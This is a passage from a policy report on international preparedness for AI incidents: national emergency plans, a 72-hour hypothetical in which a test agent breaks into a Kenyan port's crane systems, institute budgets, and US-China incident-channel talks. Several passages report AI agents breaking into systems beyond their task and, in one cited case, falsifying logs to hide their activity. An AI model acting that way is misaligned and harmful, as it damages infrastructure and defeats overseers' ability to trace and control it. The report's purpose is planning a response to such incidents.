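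The guide is closer to an AI emergency plan than the national plan is, but it covers generative AI services, so it may not apply to a model still in training. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) finds that China's measures so far mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. It recommends that regulators require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards at set thresholds. These requirements would strengthen the first two phases. The paper compares its focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so it has less to offer an official already facing an emergency.

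China is also backing international guidance on AI incidents. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, is drafting a guideline for managing security incidents in generative AI services. China's industry ministry is among the sponsors of the August 2026 draft, *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026). The agency's standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law.

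Australia has a national crisis framework that assigns each type of hazard to a minister and a coordinating department. In their article, Grundy and Sadler argue that AI incidents fit none of the listed hazards. The closest is a cyber incident, which the framework defines as an event affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that guides someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these. In such a case, the government would be unsure who was in charge, and might call in network engineers when it needed biologists and the model's developer.

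The objection is strong for that example but weaker for the Medicare breach, which affected the confidentiality of a government system and so fitted the cyber category well. Still, responders following the cyber plan would naturally look to the server in Australia, while the people who could explain the agent were in California. Grundy and Sadler want an AI plan that brings developers and data centre operators into the country's crisis meetings beforehand, settles who may authorise which action, and includes lines of communication with other countries, especially the United States. They also want the government to check that its critical infrastructure law clearly covers the companies that supply computing power for AI.

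The EU and the United States have cyber crisis arrangements that could handle some AI incidents. In June 2025, EU governments adopted a revised blueprint for large cyber crises, which links national technical teams with political leaders. In the United States, a 2016 presidential directive has the FBI lead the investigation of a major cyber incident and the Department of Homeland Security lead help for victims. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to adapt its incident playbooks to AI. Like Australia's cyber plan, these arrangements are easiest to use when the AI incident resembles a cyberattack.

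### Exchanging plans as well as triggers

Good national plans can still conflict. Suppose a developer, a data centre and a government have all agreed to treat an agent's break-in abroad as an emergency, and each has written a plan:

- The developer will ask the data centre to suspend the servers if it can't stop the agent within an hour.
- The data centre will suspend a customer's servers only on a government order.
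- The government will issue an order only after the developer has confirmed the cause in writing, which usually takes two days.

All three governments have the same trigger, and it works, but the servers keep running for two days. If the governments had exchanged only their triggers, they would have thought they were ready. They could have found the problem in an afternoon by reading each other's plans.

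Mengesha proposes that companies and governments show each other the reasoning that leads from a signal to an action. The proposal includes a Scenario Response Registry, kept by a public authority. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would check the plans for gaps and overlaps, and exercises and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. The scenarios could be widely available, but the plans would stay restricted because they could help an attacker.

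A company might file a plan and not carry it out. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with benefits such as eligibility for government contracts, and making companies post a bond that they lose if their trigger is met and they fail to act. But a company that risks losing money when its trigger is met has a reason to choose one that will seldom be met. Reviewers would therefore have to judge the triggers as well as the promised actions, and Mengesha acknowledges that companies or officials might try to influence the choice of scenarios. There is also a risk that everyone will mistake having many plans on file for being prepared.

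The smallest useful protocol needs only a few scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular tabletop exercises. Two friendly governments could start with that and a single cloud company. The governments would need to agree on what each would do if an AI disaster began, but not on how likely one is.

### What exercises should test

CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024 and used them to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents. The first took place at a Microsoft office in Virginia. The second, at Scale AI's headquarters in San Francisco, simulated an AI security incident in financial services. Participants came from federal agencies, private companies and foreign governments. The exercises mainly produced a procedure for sharing information, so they are weaker evidence about who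 could order a shutdown.

Gekker and colleagues propose more exercises to expose gaps in playbooks and clarify who has the authority to act. They interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts, and participants ranked incident playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among possible AI security projects, but not among the ten most important. Some contributors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services or develop tools for monitoring agents, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

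In their suggested scenarios, someone attacks an AI system by stealing the model, feeding it malicious inputs or tampering with its training. In the break-ins of 2026, the AI system was the intruder, and its owner was slow to realise it. An exercise based on those cases would place the developer's team and the victim's team in different countries, give them different facts, and time how long they took to find each other. It should also start at night and require the players to call the real telephone numbers.

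### Three countries, 72 hours

The invented case below could serve as the script. A company in California is testing an agent on rented servers in Malaysia. The agent gets into the computers that run the cranes at the port of Mombasa in Kenya, and the cranes stop.

"No owner" means that none of the international texts compared earlier assigns the decision to a named office. National law may cover part of the decision, and a capable official might act anyway.

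| Hour | What has happened | Decision needed | Who owns it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cranes stop | Disconnect the port's control system | The port |
| 3 | The company's monitor raises an alarm | Stop the test | The company |
| 4 | The company finds Kenyan network addresses in its logs | Make sure the Kenyan government knows | No owner |
| 6 | A program that the agent started is still running on another customer's servers in Malaysia | Suspend those servers, which also handle bookings for clinics | No owner for weighing Kenya's losses against Malaysia's |
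| 10 | The company wants to erase the agent's files; Kenya wants them as evidence | Decide what to preserve, and where | No owner |
| 16 | Kenyan politicians blame a foreign state | Assure Kenya that this was no attack | Partly: the US government can speak, but nobody has to check the company's account first |
| 24 | Engineers find that ports in 30 countries use the same flawed software | Make sure that all of them hear about it | No owner |
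| 36 | The company's customers are using a version of the same model | Withdraw it everywhere | The company; the European Commission can ask for this within the EU |
| 48 | Journalists have part of the story, and no patch exists | Agree on when to publish the flaw | No owner |
| 60 | The Malaysian data centre wants to restart the servers | Decide that it is safe | No owner |
| 72 | The cranes are working again | End the emergency and appoint investigators | No owner |

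Seven of the eleven decisions have no owner. Three do, and those are made by a company or a port about its own systems. Most of the others need one country to do something for another, or several countries to agree.

The decision at hour 6 is the most urgent. Suppose the stopped port loses $3 million an hour, and suspending the servers would cost the clinics and other Malaysian customers $1 million an hour. Suspension would save a net $2 million an hour, but a Malaysian official who orders it imposes a loss on Malaysians to help Kenyans, and may have to explain this to a minister. The three countries could agree beforehand that the host will suspend servers for up to six hours at the request of the developer's government, and that the developer will compensate other customers. The clinics would still need to take bookings on paper. A doctor may reasonably object that money doesn't compensate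 a patient who misses treatment, so the rule would need an exception for urgent care.

Under China's national plan, whoever starts an emergency response also ends it. Here, that rule would put Malaysia in charge of restarting the servers at hour 60. But Malaysia can't see whether the port has removed everything the agent left behind, so the rule would need to require Kenya's signature as well.

Of the seven decisions that no one is responsible for, three are telling Kenya, warning the other ports and agreeing on when to publish. Governments could settle these mainly by choosing an office to handle them and giving it a phone line. For the other four, an official in one country would need some power over machines, evidence or people in another, or a promise that someone there would use that power on request.

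## Who has the staff, money and model access to carry out a protocol?

An international warning line needs at least one person on duty at all times. If staff work 40 hours a week, covering all 168 hours takes more than four people, and about six after allowing for leave, illness and training. NIST's budget request for 2027 lists a mid-level technical post at about $144,000 a year before benefits. With benefits at the rate in the same request, six such people would cost about $1.2 million a year. A government that already runs a cyber operations centre through the night could add the job there for much less.

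A duty officer can pass on a warning but usually can't judge it and has no power to make a foreign company hand over its logs.

### What each task needs

| Capacity | What it is for | When |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officers at all hours | Receiving a warning, calling the right people, keeping a record | First minutes |
| Secure communications | Sending details of unpatched flaws, stolen passwords and company secrets | First hour |
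| Technical staff | Reading logs, judging severity, telling a victim what to disconnect | First hours |
| Legal authority over developers | Requiring reports, preserving evidence, ordering a suspension | First hours and days |
| Access to models and logs | Confirming that an agent has stopped, finding out why it acted | First day onwards |
| Computing resources | Running the model again to reproduce the behaviour and test a fix | Days and weeks |

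Duty officers, a secure line and one engineer on call are enough for a country to take part in a warning system. Investigating an incident, or checking a company's account of one, requires the more expensive kinds of capacity.

The protocol would need an ordinary encrypted channel in addition to the classified networks that governments use to talk to each other. A warning about an unpatched flaw has to reach both the hospital technician, who can't log in to a classified network, and the developer's engineers, who may not have clearance. The offices would need to exchange names and keys for this channel in advance.

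### Washington and London

Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Project Syndicate, October 2026) that CAISSI, the American testing centre, has an annual budget of $15 million, while the UK's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million a year. They add that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

The American figure of $15 million is right, but about a third of it is temporary. Congress's 2026 spending agreement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, allows the centre "up to" $10 million, the same as in the two previous years. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the other $5 million is half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

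The British figure comes from press accounts, which roughly agree. Transformer puts the institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's. That works out to nearly $90 million, or about £67 million at October's exchange rate. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes $10 million as about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a budget of about $80 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an additional £120 million for the institute but doesn't specify over how many years.

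The difference in staff is smaller but still large. DSIT, the science ministry that has housed the British institute, reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models. Transformer says the institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, CAISI, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people.

In NIST's budget request, the Trump administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 posts. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the new total as $28 million, apparently because it measures the increase from the 2026 budget before cost adjustments. The posts include five evaluation scientists, five AI research scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber work, but none of the job titles is for a duty officer. NIST would measure the centre's progress by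 the number of test reports it publishes, which would double to eight in 2027.

That measure already looks awkward, because in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed one in April after four days, his successor resigned after about three months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. According to the Associated Press, two former officials say the administration recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, and in an emergency it might help a warning reach someone who can act on it.

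Higher budgets alone won't solve the hiring problem. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports testimony by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that the people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come for short "tours of duty". A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, believes the centre needs closer to $100 million. Short tours may suit testing, where each project has an end, but they suit incident response less well because responders in different countries work faster when they already know each other.

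The British government has begun to pay for incident work specifically. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that its October budget includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. No comparable American unit has a published budget. But the British institute has also had upheaval, because a new government decided in July to break up its parent ministry. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords quoted in Computer Weekly, expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models.

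The British institute also lacks legal power over developers. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that a minister told the Lords in June that the institute has early access to models because developers respect it. The government is considering rules on reporting serious incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objects that the plans contain no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty for developers. Any reporting rule might apply only to the hospitals and utilities that suffer an incident.

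### Brussels and Beijing

The EU's AI Office has the legal authority that the American and British institutes lack. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Independent experts on an official panel can also alert the office when they suspect a serious risk, which gives it some of the WHO's ability to act on outside reports.

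The office's weaker point is probably staff. In 2025 the European Commission said the office employed more than 125 people, but they included lawyers, economists and policy staff, and they also worked on promoting AI in Europe. The office has to supervise every large developer that sells there. Its authority is also limited to the European market, so it might have had little power over the model that broke into the Medicare portal.

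Lee and Hedlin describe a different arrangement in China. The state has broad authority over technology companies, but it has split the oversight of AI among several bodies:

- The Cyberspace Administration sets safety requirements such as testing and traceability.
- The National Development and Reform Commission weighs the effects on investment.
- The industry ministry and the science ministry share other parts of the work.
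- The commerce ministry handles exports and technology transfer.

China has no central testing institute with a specific mandate, and some of its agencies lack technical skill. Many of the most experienced people work in private research institutes, which can't require a company to open its models or logs. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss holding back the most advanced models, so companies may well cooperate without a formal procedure. But a foreign duty officer with an urgent question would not easily know which agency to call.

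| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | CAISSI | AI Security Institute | AI Office | None; several agencies |
| Money a year | About $15 million | Nearly $90 million, before the October increase | Part of the Commission's budget | Spread across agencies |
| Staff | A few dozen; 34 more posts requested | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025, not all technical | Spread across agencies |
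| Power over developers | None | None | Yes, for the European market | Broad, but divided |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies | Depends on the planned market | At officials' request |

None of these arrangements combines strong technical staff, legal authority and early access in one office. A protocol can still work if one office can call on another for what it lacks. It has to name who makes the call, and the two offices should have practised it. For example, CAISSI's engineers could read a developer's logs while another department with the legal power to do so ordered the company to preserve them.

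### What the institutes have done together

The institutes' network, now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

For the first joint test, American, British and Singaporean staff examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts missing from a text it had been given. Small differences in method affected the scores. Singapore led a second exercise, which compared how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages.

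In the third exercise, which the British institute described in July 2025, the institutes moved on to agents and looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, rather than to rank the models. They found that settings such as the number of attempts an agent gets can affect its results, and that testers need to read the record of what it did as well as its score. In comments to the Associated Press, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Berkeley, makes a similar point about agents that book flights. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, which a check of the booking would miss.

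The number of attempts an institute allows can greatly change the success rate it reports. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a test server on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 10 percent, while one that allows ten will report about 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10) for the same agent. If a protocol set its trigger at 50 percent, only the second institute's government would raise an alarm.

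Chance also matters when the behaviour is rare. British testers saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. If that were the true rate, another institute that ran the test 30 times would have about a one in thirteen chance of seeing none, and might then truthfully tell its government that it had found no problem.

Institutes also test different things. The World Internet Conference report notes that testers can reach different conclusions about the same model when they sort risks differently or set it different tasks. It recommends separating what a model can do from the risk that remains once its safeguards are on. An official who compares one result of each kind may think the institutes disagree when they have answered different questions.

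The network has no duty desk and no role in incidents. Its work could still help during one, because engineers who have run the same test know which settings to ask about when a colleague abroad sends them a log. Adding a list of emergency contacts would take the network well beyond its measurement work, and members whose institutes have no operational role might have to name another office as their contact.

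### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments can't visit a frontier developer's headquarters because it is in another country. This is true of all twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, which they call AI middle powers. A jurisdiction qualified if it mattered as a market or a rule-maker and if, according to outside estimates, no developer based there had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. France and Canada are close to the threshold because Mistral and Cohere are based there.

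The study covered risk assessment, incident reporting, model evaluations and prohibitions on certain conduct. When the researchers confirmed that a jurisdiction had nothing in one of these areas, they recorded that too. They asked local experts to help check the results, which are current as of 30 July 2026.

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one provision in all four areas, but only five had more than one in each. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities generally have to wait for someone to misuse a system before they can act. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predate general-purpose AI.

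The age of those mandates is a practical problem for a protocol because it often means that legal authority and technical skill are in separate organizations, as they are in Beijing. A data protection authority may have the power to demand records but no one who can interpret an agent's log, and the evaluation institute that employs such a person may have no power to get the log. The finding doesn't show that the older bodies are incompetent, and an older telecommunications regulator may be the only office with staff on duty at night.

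The World Internet Conference ratings of 24 countries give a rough idea of their practical readiness. More countries were prepared to identify a problem than to deal with it. Sixteen could monitor and identify signs of risk, but only around 40 percent had stable arrangements for responding to an incident, recovering from it and reviewing it afterwards. Seven had stable arrangements for cross-border notification and exercises, and five had them for controlling a system's permissions and deployment.

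Readiness was higher in rich countries, but the sample included only three low-income or lower-middle-income countries, too few to say much about the poorer half of the world. Income also didn't explain all the differences, since countries with similar overall readiness had different strengths.

Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that middle powers have misjudged what they can achieve. He thinks they can't bind the United States and that their best option is to govern how people use AI at home. Schwab and colleagues accept that these countries are unlikely to write treaties that constrain frontier laboratories, but think they could build the operational machinery around such treaties.

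Leicht's criticism applies less to warnings than to limits on development, because a country can supply useful evidence without controlling anyone. Local technicians can preserve and share the victim's logs, and a country that hosts data centres can examine the machines. Kenyan testers can find out whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili, which a laboratory in California may not have checked.

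Developers hold most of what these countries lack. The countries can't see the training run or question the staff, and they often can't tell whether the company has stopped the agent. With a larger budget, they could hire people to read a developer's logs, but they would still need access to those logs.

### Access that another government can stop

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's newest models, and suspended foreign nationals' access to them. Accounts of the reasons differ. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, which relies on the news agency UPI, mentions a dispute over the company's models and the Pentagon. Transformer describes a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISSI seems to have tested a model days before it went offline, but apparently had little influence on the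 decision.

American export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. A control of this kind could shut out a foreign institute's testers and, depending on its wording, some of the developer's own engineers. The British institute had already done part of its work, since Anthropic's published assessment of the models lists flaws the institute found. The accounts don't establish whether its staff kept any access during the suspension. If they lost it, they could still have used their earlier results, but not run the models again to investigate a new incident.

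The British institute lost access later in the year. In September, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testers had finished, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes a broader block on testing bodies outside the United States. On 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that testing had resumed, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

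For several weeks, the best-funded national testing institute in this comparison could not examine some of the models it most needed to see, even though its budget and staff had not changed. The American government may reasonably have wanted to know what a model can do before any foreign government did. But an institute whose access depends on the goodwill of both the company and the American government can't promise its own ministers that it will be able to help in an emergency.

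A testing agreement lets an institute try out a model before release, but it doesn't necessarily entitle anyone to the records of a training run that went wrong. In 2026 those records held most of the evidence, so a protocol would need a separate clause on access to them. The American government could issue a standing export licence letting named responders in other countries see the relevant logs for a limited time. Responders would need the agent's commands and network traffic, but seldom the model's weights.

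### Sharing an institute

Small countries could share staff and computing that they can't afford alone. Suppose twelve governments each have $2 million a year to spend on technical work. At American rates of pay and benefits, each could hire about ten specialists and would have nothing left for computing. If they pooled their money, they could employ sixty specialists and still have about $12 million for computing. The team would also be large enough to include experts in biology or industrial control systems, whom each country might need at most once a year.

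Countries could also share the night shift. Offices in Malaysia, Kenya and Chile could cover all 24 hours if each worked eight hours during its own day or early evening. Every country would still need someone on call at night, but staff working during their own day or early evening would do most of the monitoring.

Europe already has a regional version in the AI Office, which acts for 27 countries and has legal power over developers in a large market. A group of countries without a common market would find it harder to get such power. Sharing tools is easier and needs no common institution. The British institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and any country with competent engineers can use it. The World Internet Conference report recommends this kind of support, with tools that countries can maintain themselves.

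Another candidate is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish in Shanghai in July 2026. Its stated purposes include safe and fair AI development. The chair of a conference held at the same time called for early warning, emergency response and international crisis management, but the chair's statement doesn't give the new organisation any duties.

The objection to pooling is that members come to depend on whoever hosts the institute or supplies its models. Narayan has made the general argument for Britain, saying that if the state can't meaningfully control the technology it relies on, neither can the people it represents. A country that closes its own small team to join a shared one could be left with no one who understands the warnings it receives. The host could also put its own hospitals first when an incident hits several members at once, and would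 be under great pressure at home to do so.

Research cited by Schwab and colleagues finds that international AI governance neglects the priorities of most of the world's countries. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI treaty, and none of them was African. A shared institute with the same membership would probably assign its first testers to the risks and languages its founders care about.

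September's interruption weakens the objection somewhat, because a well-funded, fully national institute also proved dependent. Staying out of a shared institute doesn't give a country access to American models. A group of twelve might get better terms than any member could alone, since developers want to sell in all twelve markets. But the risk of losing local skill is real, which suggests pooling the testing and computing while each country keeps its own duty officer and at least one engineer. The members could rotate those engineers through the shared institute and agree, before any incident, whose calls the institute will answer first.

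## What stops states from sharing warnings and acting together?

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so the channel could become more useful than any of the frameworks compared earlier. But neither the summit texts nor the public accounts of the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, define an incident, give a contact point or require either government to use the channel.

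### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI in May 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that they then went more than two years without another. The two countries' presidents agreed in May 2026 to restart the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in early September, in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side.

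Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. The United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026). After the Trump–Xi summit, the two governments published separate lists of results, the White House in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

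The table separates what each side put in its September list from what officials said later.

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | In the list: agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | In the list: agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Dialogue | In the list: the Super Intelligence Dialogue | In the list: the AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | In the list: "by November 2026" | In the list: "in November 2026" |
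| Calling AI "super intelligence" | In the list: both leaders agreed to do so | Not in the list, which uses "AI" |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Not in the list | In the list: to conclude as soon as possible |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech, 10 November | Not in the list |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | Not in the list; Xi spoke in Shenzhen of keeping AI under human control |

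The difference in vocabulary is probably harmless. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The more interesting difference is that the American list, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints almost in full, includes two giant pandas but omits the memorandum on military crisis communication.

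Both lists commit the governments to establish a channel but do not require them to use it. The American proposal of 20 September included a rough threshold, national security, which neither list kept. The day after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what kind of notice each side would give.

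Bessent returned to the subject in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, paraphrased him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as saying the channel would let either side "promptly" warn the other about "serious" incidents. The words "promptly" and "serious" are a first step towards a deadline and a threshold, but Bessent gave no number for either.

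It isn't clear whether the dialogue's promised November session took place. China's commerce ministry had said that Bessent and He Lifeng would lead the dialogue and had already held the first session. The next would follow before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The Korea Times, however, thought the American wording probably referred to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, a short exchange between Trump and Xi could count as the session. Xi did call there for closer communication on AI safety risks, as Global Times (2026) reports from the Chinese state news agency. That report mentions no separate session, but it was published with eleven days of November left.

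The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. After Xi met President Biden in Lima in November 2024, both governments recorded a narrower understanding in writing, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An official could hold either government to that wording, but for the wider 2026 understanding would have only one side's television interview and would have to guess what "major" and "involved" meant.

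### What a warning gives away

Any warning can show a rival what the sender's models can do and where its defences are weak. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the planned US-China channel could stay useful in tense periods, but only if both sides protect sensitive information.

Governments have chosen secrecy over warning before. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to lock computers around the world, including those of British hospitals that hadn't installed the patch. An earlier warning would have protected the hospitals, but the agency would have lost a valuable way into other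 countries' computers.

If an AI agent escaped through an unknown flaw, its government would face the same choice. It would probably choose secrecy, given that Trump asked American companies in September to keep their newest models even from British testers.

Even if a first notice leaves out the sensitive details, the recipient will ask follow-up questions, as any competent engineer would.

### Accident or attack?

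In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq. After several weeks, investigators found that the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

When an AI agent breaks into a system, there may be no human intruder to find. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doesn't see how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if an agent like OpenAI's got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, distinguished in comments to VOA between accidents or unexpected behaviour during research and deliberate attacks that use AI. She added that anything affecting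 the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

Her division is sensible, but the victim can rarely apply it, because a break-in may look the same on the victim's server whether or not someone ordered it, and the records of what the developer told the agent are in the other country. Those records can also mislead an honest developer. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

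The uncertainty also discourages governments from sending warnings. A government that says "this was our company's agent, and it was an accident" confirms where the intrusion came from but cannot prove the rest. If it says nothing, the victim may never trace the intrusion or learn that it was an accident.

### Military systems

Many AI agreements, including the Council of Europe's convention, leave out defence. Neither summit list excludes military incidents from the new channel, but the two governments use different people for military crises. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, led by a Pentagon official and a Chinese colonel, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The American side gave no details of any agreement.

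Separate channels make sense for separate problems, but an AI agent could easily cause an incident that falls under both. Suppose an American contractor is testing a logistics agent for the Air Force, and the agent gets into the computers of a Chinese port that also serves the Chinese navy. The Treasury might consider this a matter for the Pentagon, while the Pentagon might consider it an AI incident for the Treasury to handle. The two governments would need a rule for passing messages between the channels, and they have not published one.

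The gap becomes more dangerous when militaries make decisions faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an adversary. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on its recommendations. He also concedes that specialists still lack concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. Without those scenarios, negotiators would struggle to list the military events that require a call.

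### Copied models and restricted chips

Distillation is training one model on another's answers, which can transfer some of the second model's abilities at low cost. On 8 September, twelve days before the talks in New York, three American agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge (Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). One of those agencies, CISA, would be a natural choice for sending technical warnings abroad.

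Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, told Congress that distillation is "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He may be right about the copying, and Beijing may still prefer to deal with him because he has influence with the president. But the accusation makes one of the proposed automatic triggers, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, almost unusable. If Washington thinks a Chinese company is the likely thief, it is unlikely to call Beijing for help, and a Chinese official who took the call would have to respond to an accusation.

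Chip controls also discourage warnings. The US Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, to cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. If a Chinese company lost control of an agent on rented servers in Malaysia, a useful warning would give the servers' addresses. Washington would then know where the company had been getting its chips, and the company might lose access to them a month later.

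Washington might also use a report of any serious incident to argue for more controls. Bessent has already called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers are using them. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls whatever happened in the talks, and thought it had asked for the talks because it feared losing the race. Chinese officials who share this view would see little reason to give Washington evidence.

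So far the two governments have kept these disputes separate from the channel. Reuters reported that the New York talks didn't cover chip controls, and China's ministries objected to the November rules without cancelling the Shenzhen meeting. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), some analysts see the new chip rules as a test of how long this separation can last.

### Opposition to global rules

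Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. He still agreed to the incident channel, which suggests that he objects to rules that limit what American companies build. A bilateral phone line doesn't limit them, and it needs no international body with authority over either country.

The objection is a bigger obstacle to acting together than to sharing warnings, because the administration would probably treat a promise to suspend a model or a data centre at another country's request as a limit on American companies. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He argues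 that China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to stop.

### A line that either side can drop

China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore contact in November 2023, but UA.News reports that they have rarely used the line since.

In the months in between, on 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Armed forces keep communication lines for events like this. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers, but China declined. Its defence ministry said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

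American officials see a hotline as a safety device that is needed most when relations are bad. China has often treated contact as something the other side must earn through its behaviour. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a similar difference over the earlier AI dialogue. Washington saw it as a specialised way of managing risk, while Beijing seemed to regard it more as a pillar of the wider relationship, like the climate talks, which China also suspended in August 2022.

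The new dialogue falls under the two countries' trade consultations, so it is also exposed to trade disputes. The presidents extended the trade truce by two months beyond its 10 November end date, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The people responsible for AI warnings could therefore be in a tariff fight by mid-January. It would be safer to put the duty desk in less political bodies, such as the two national computer emergency teams, and have Bessent and He Lifeng supervise from a distance.

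### When silence is the better deal
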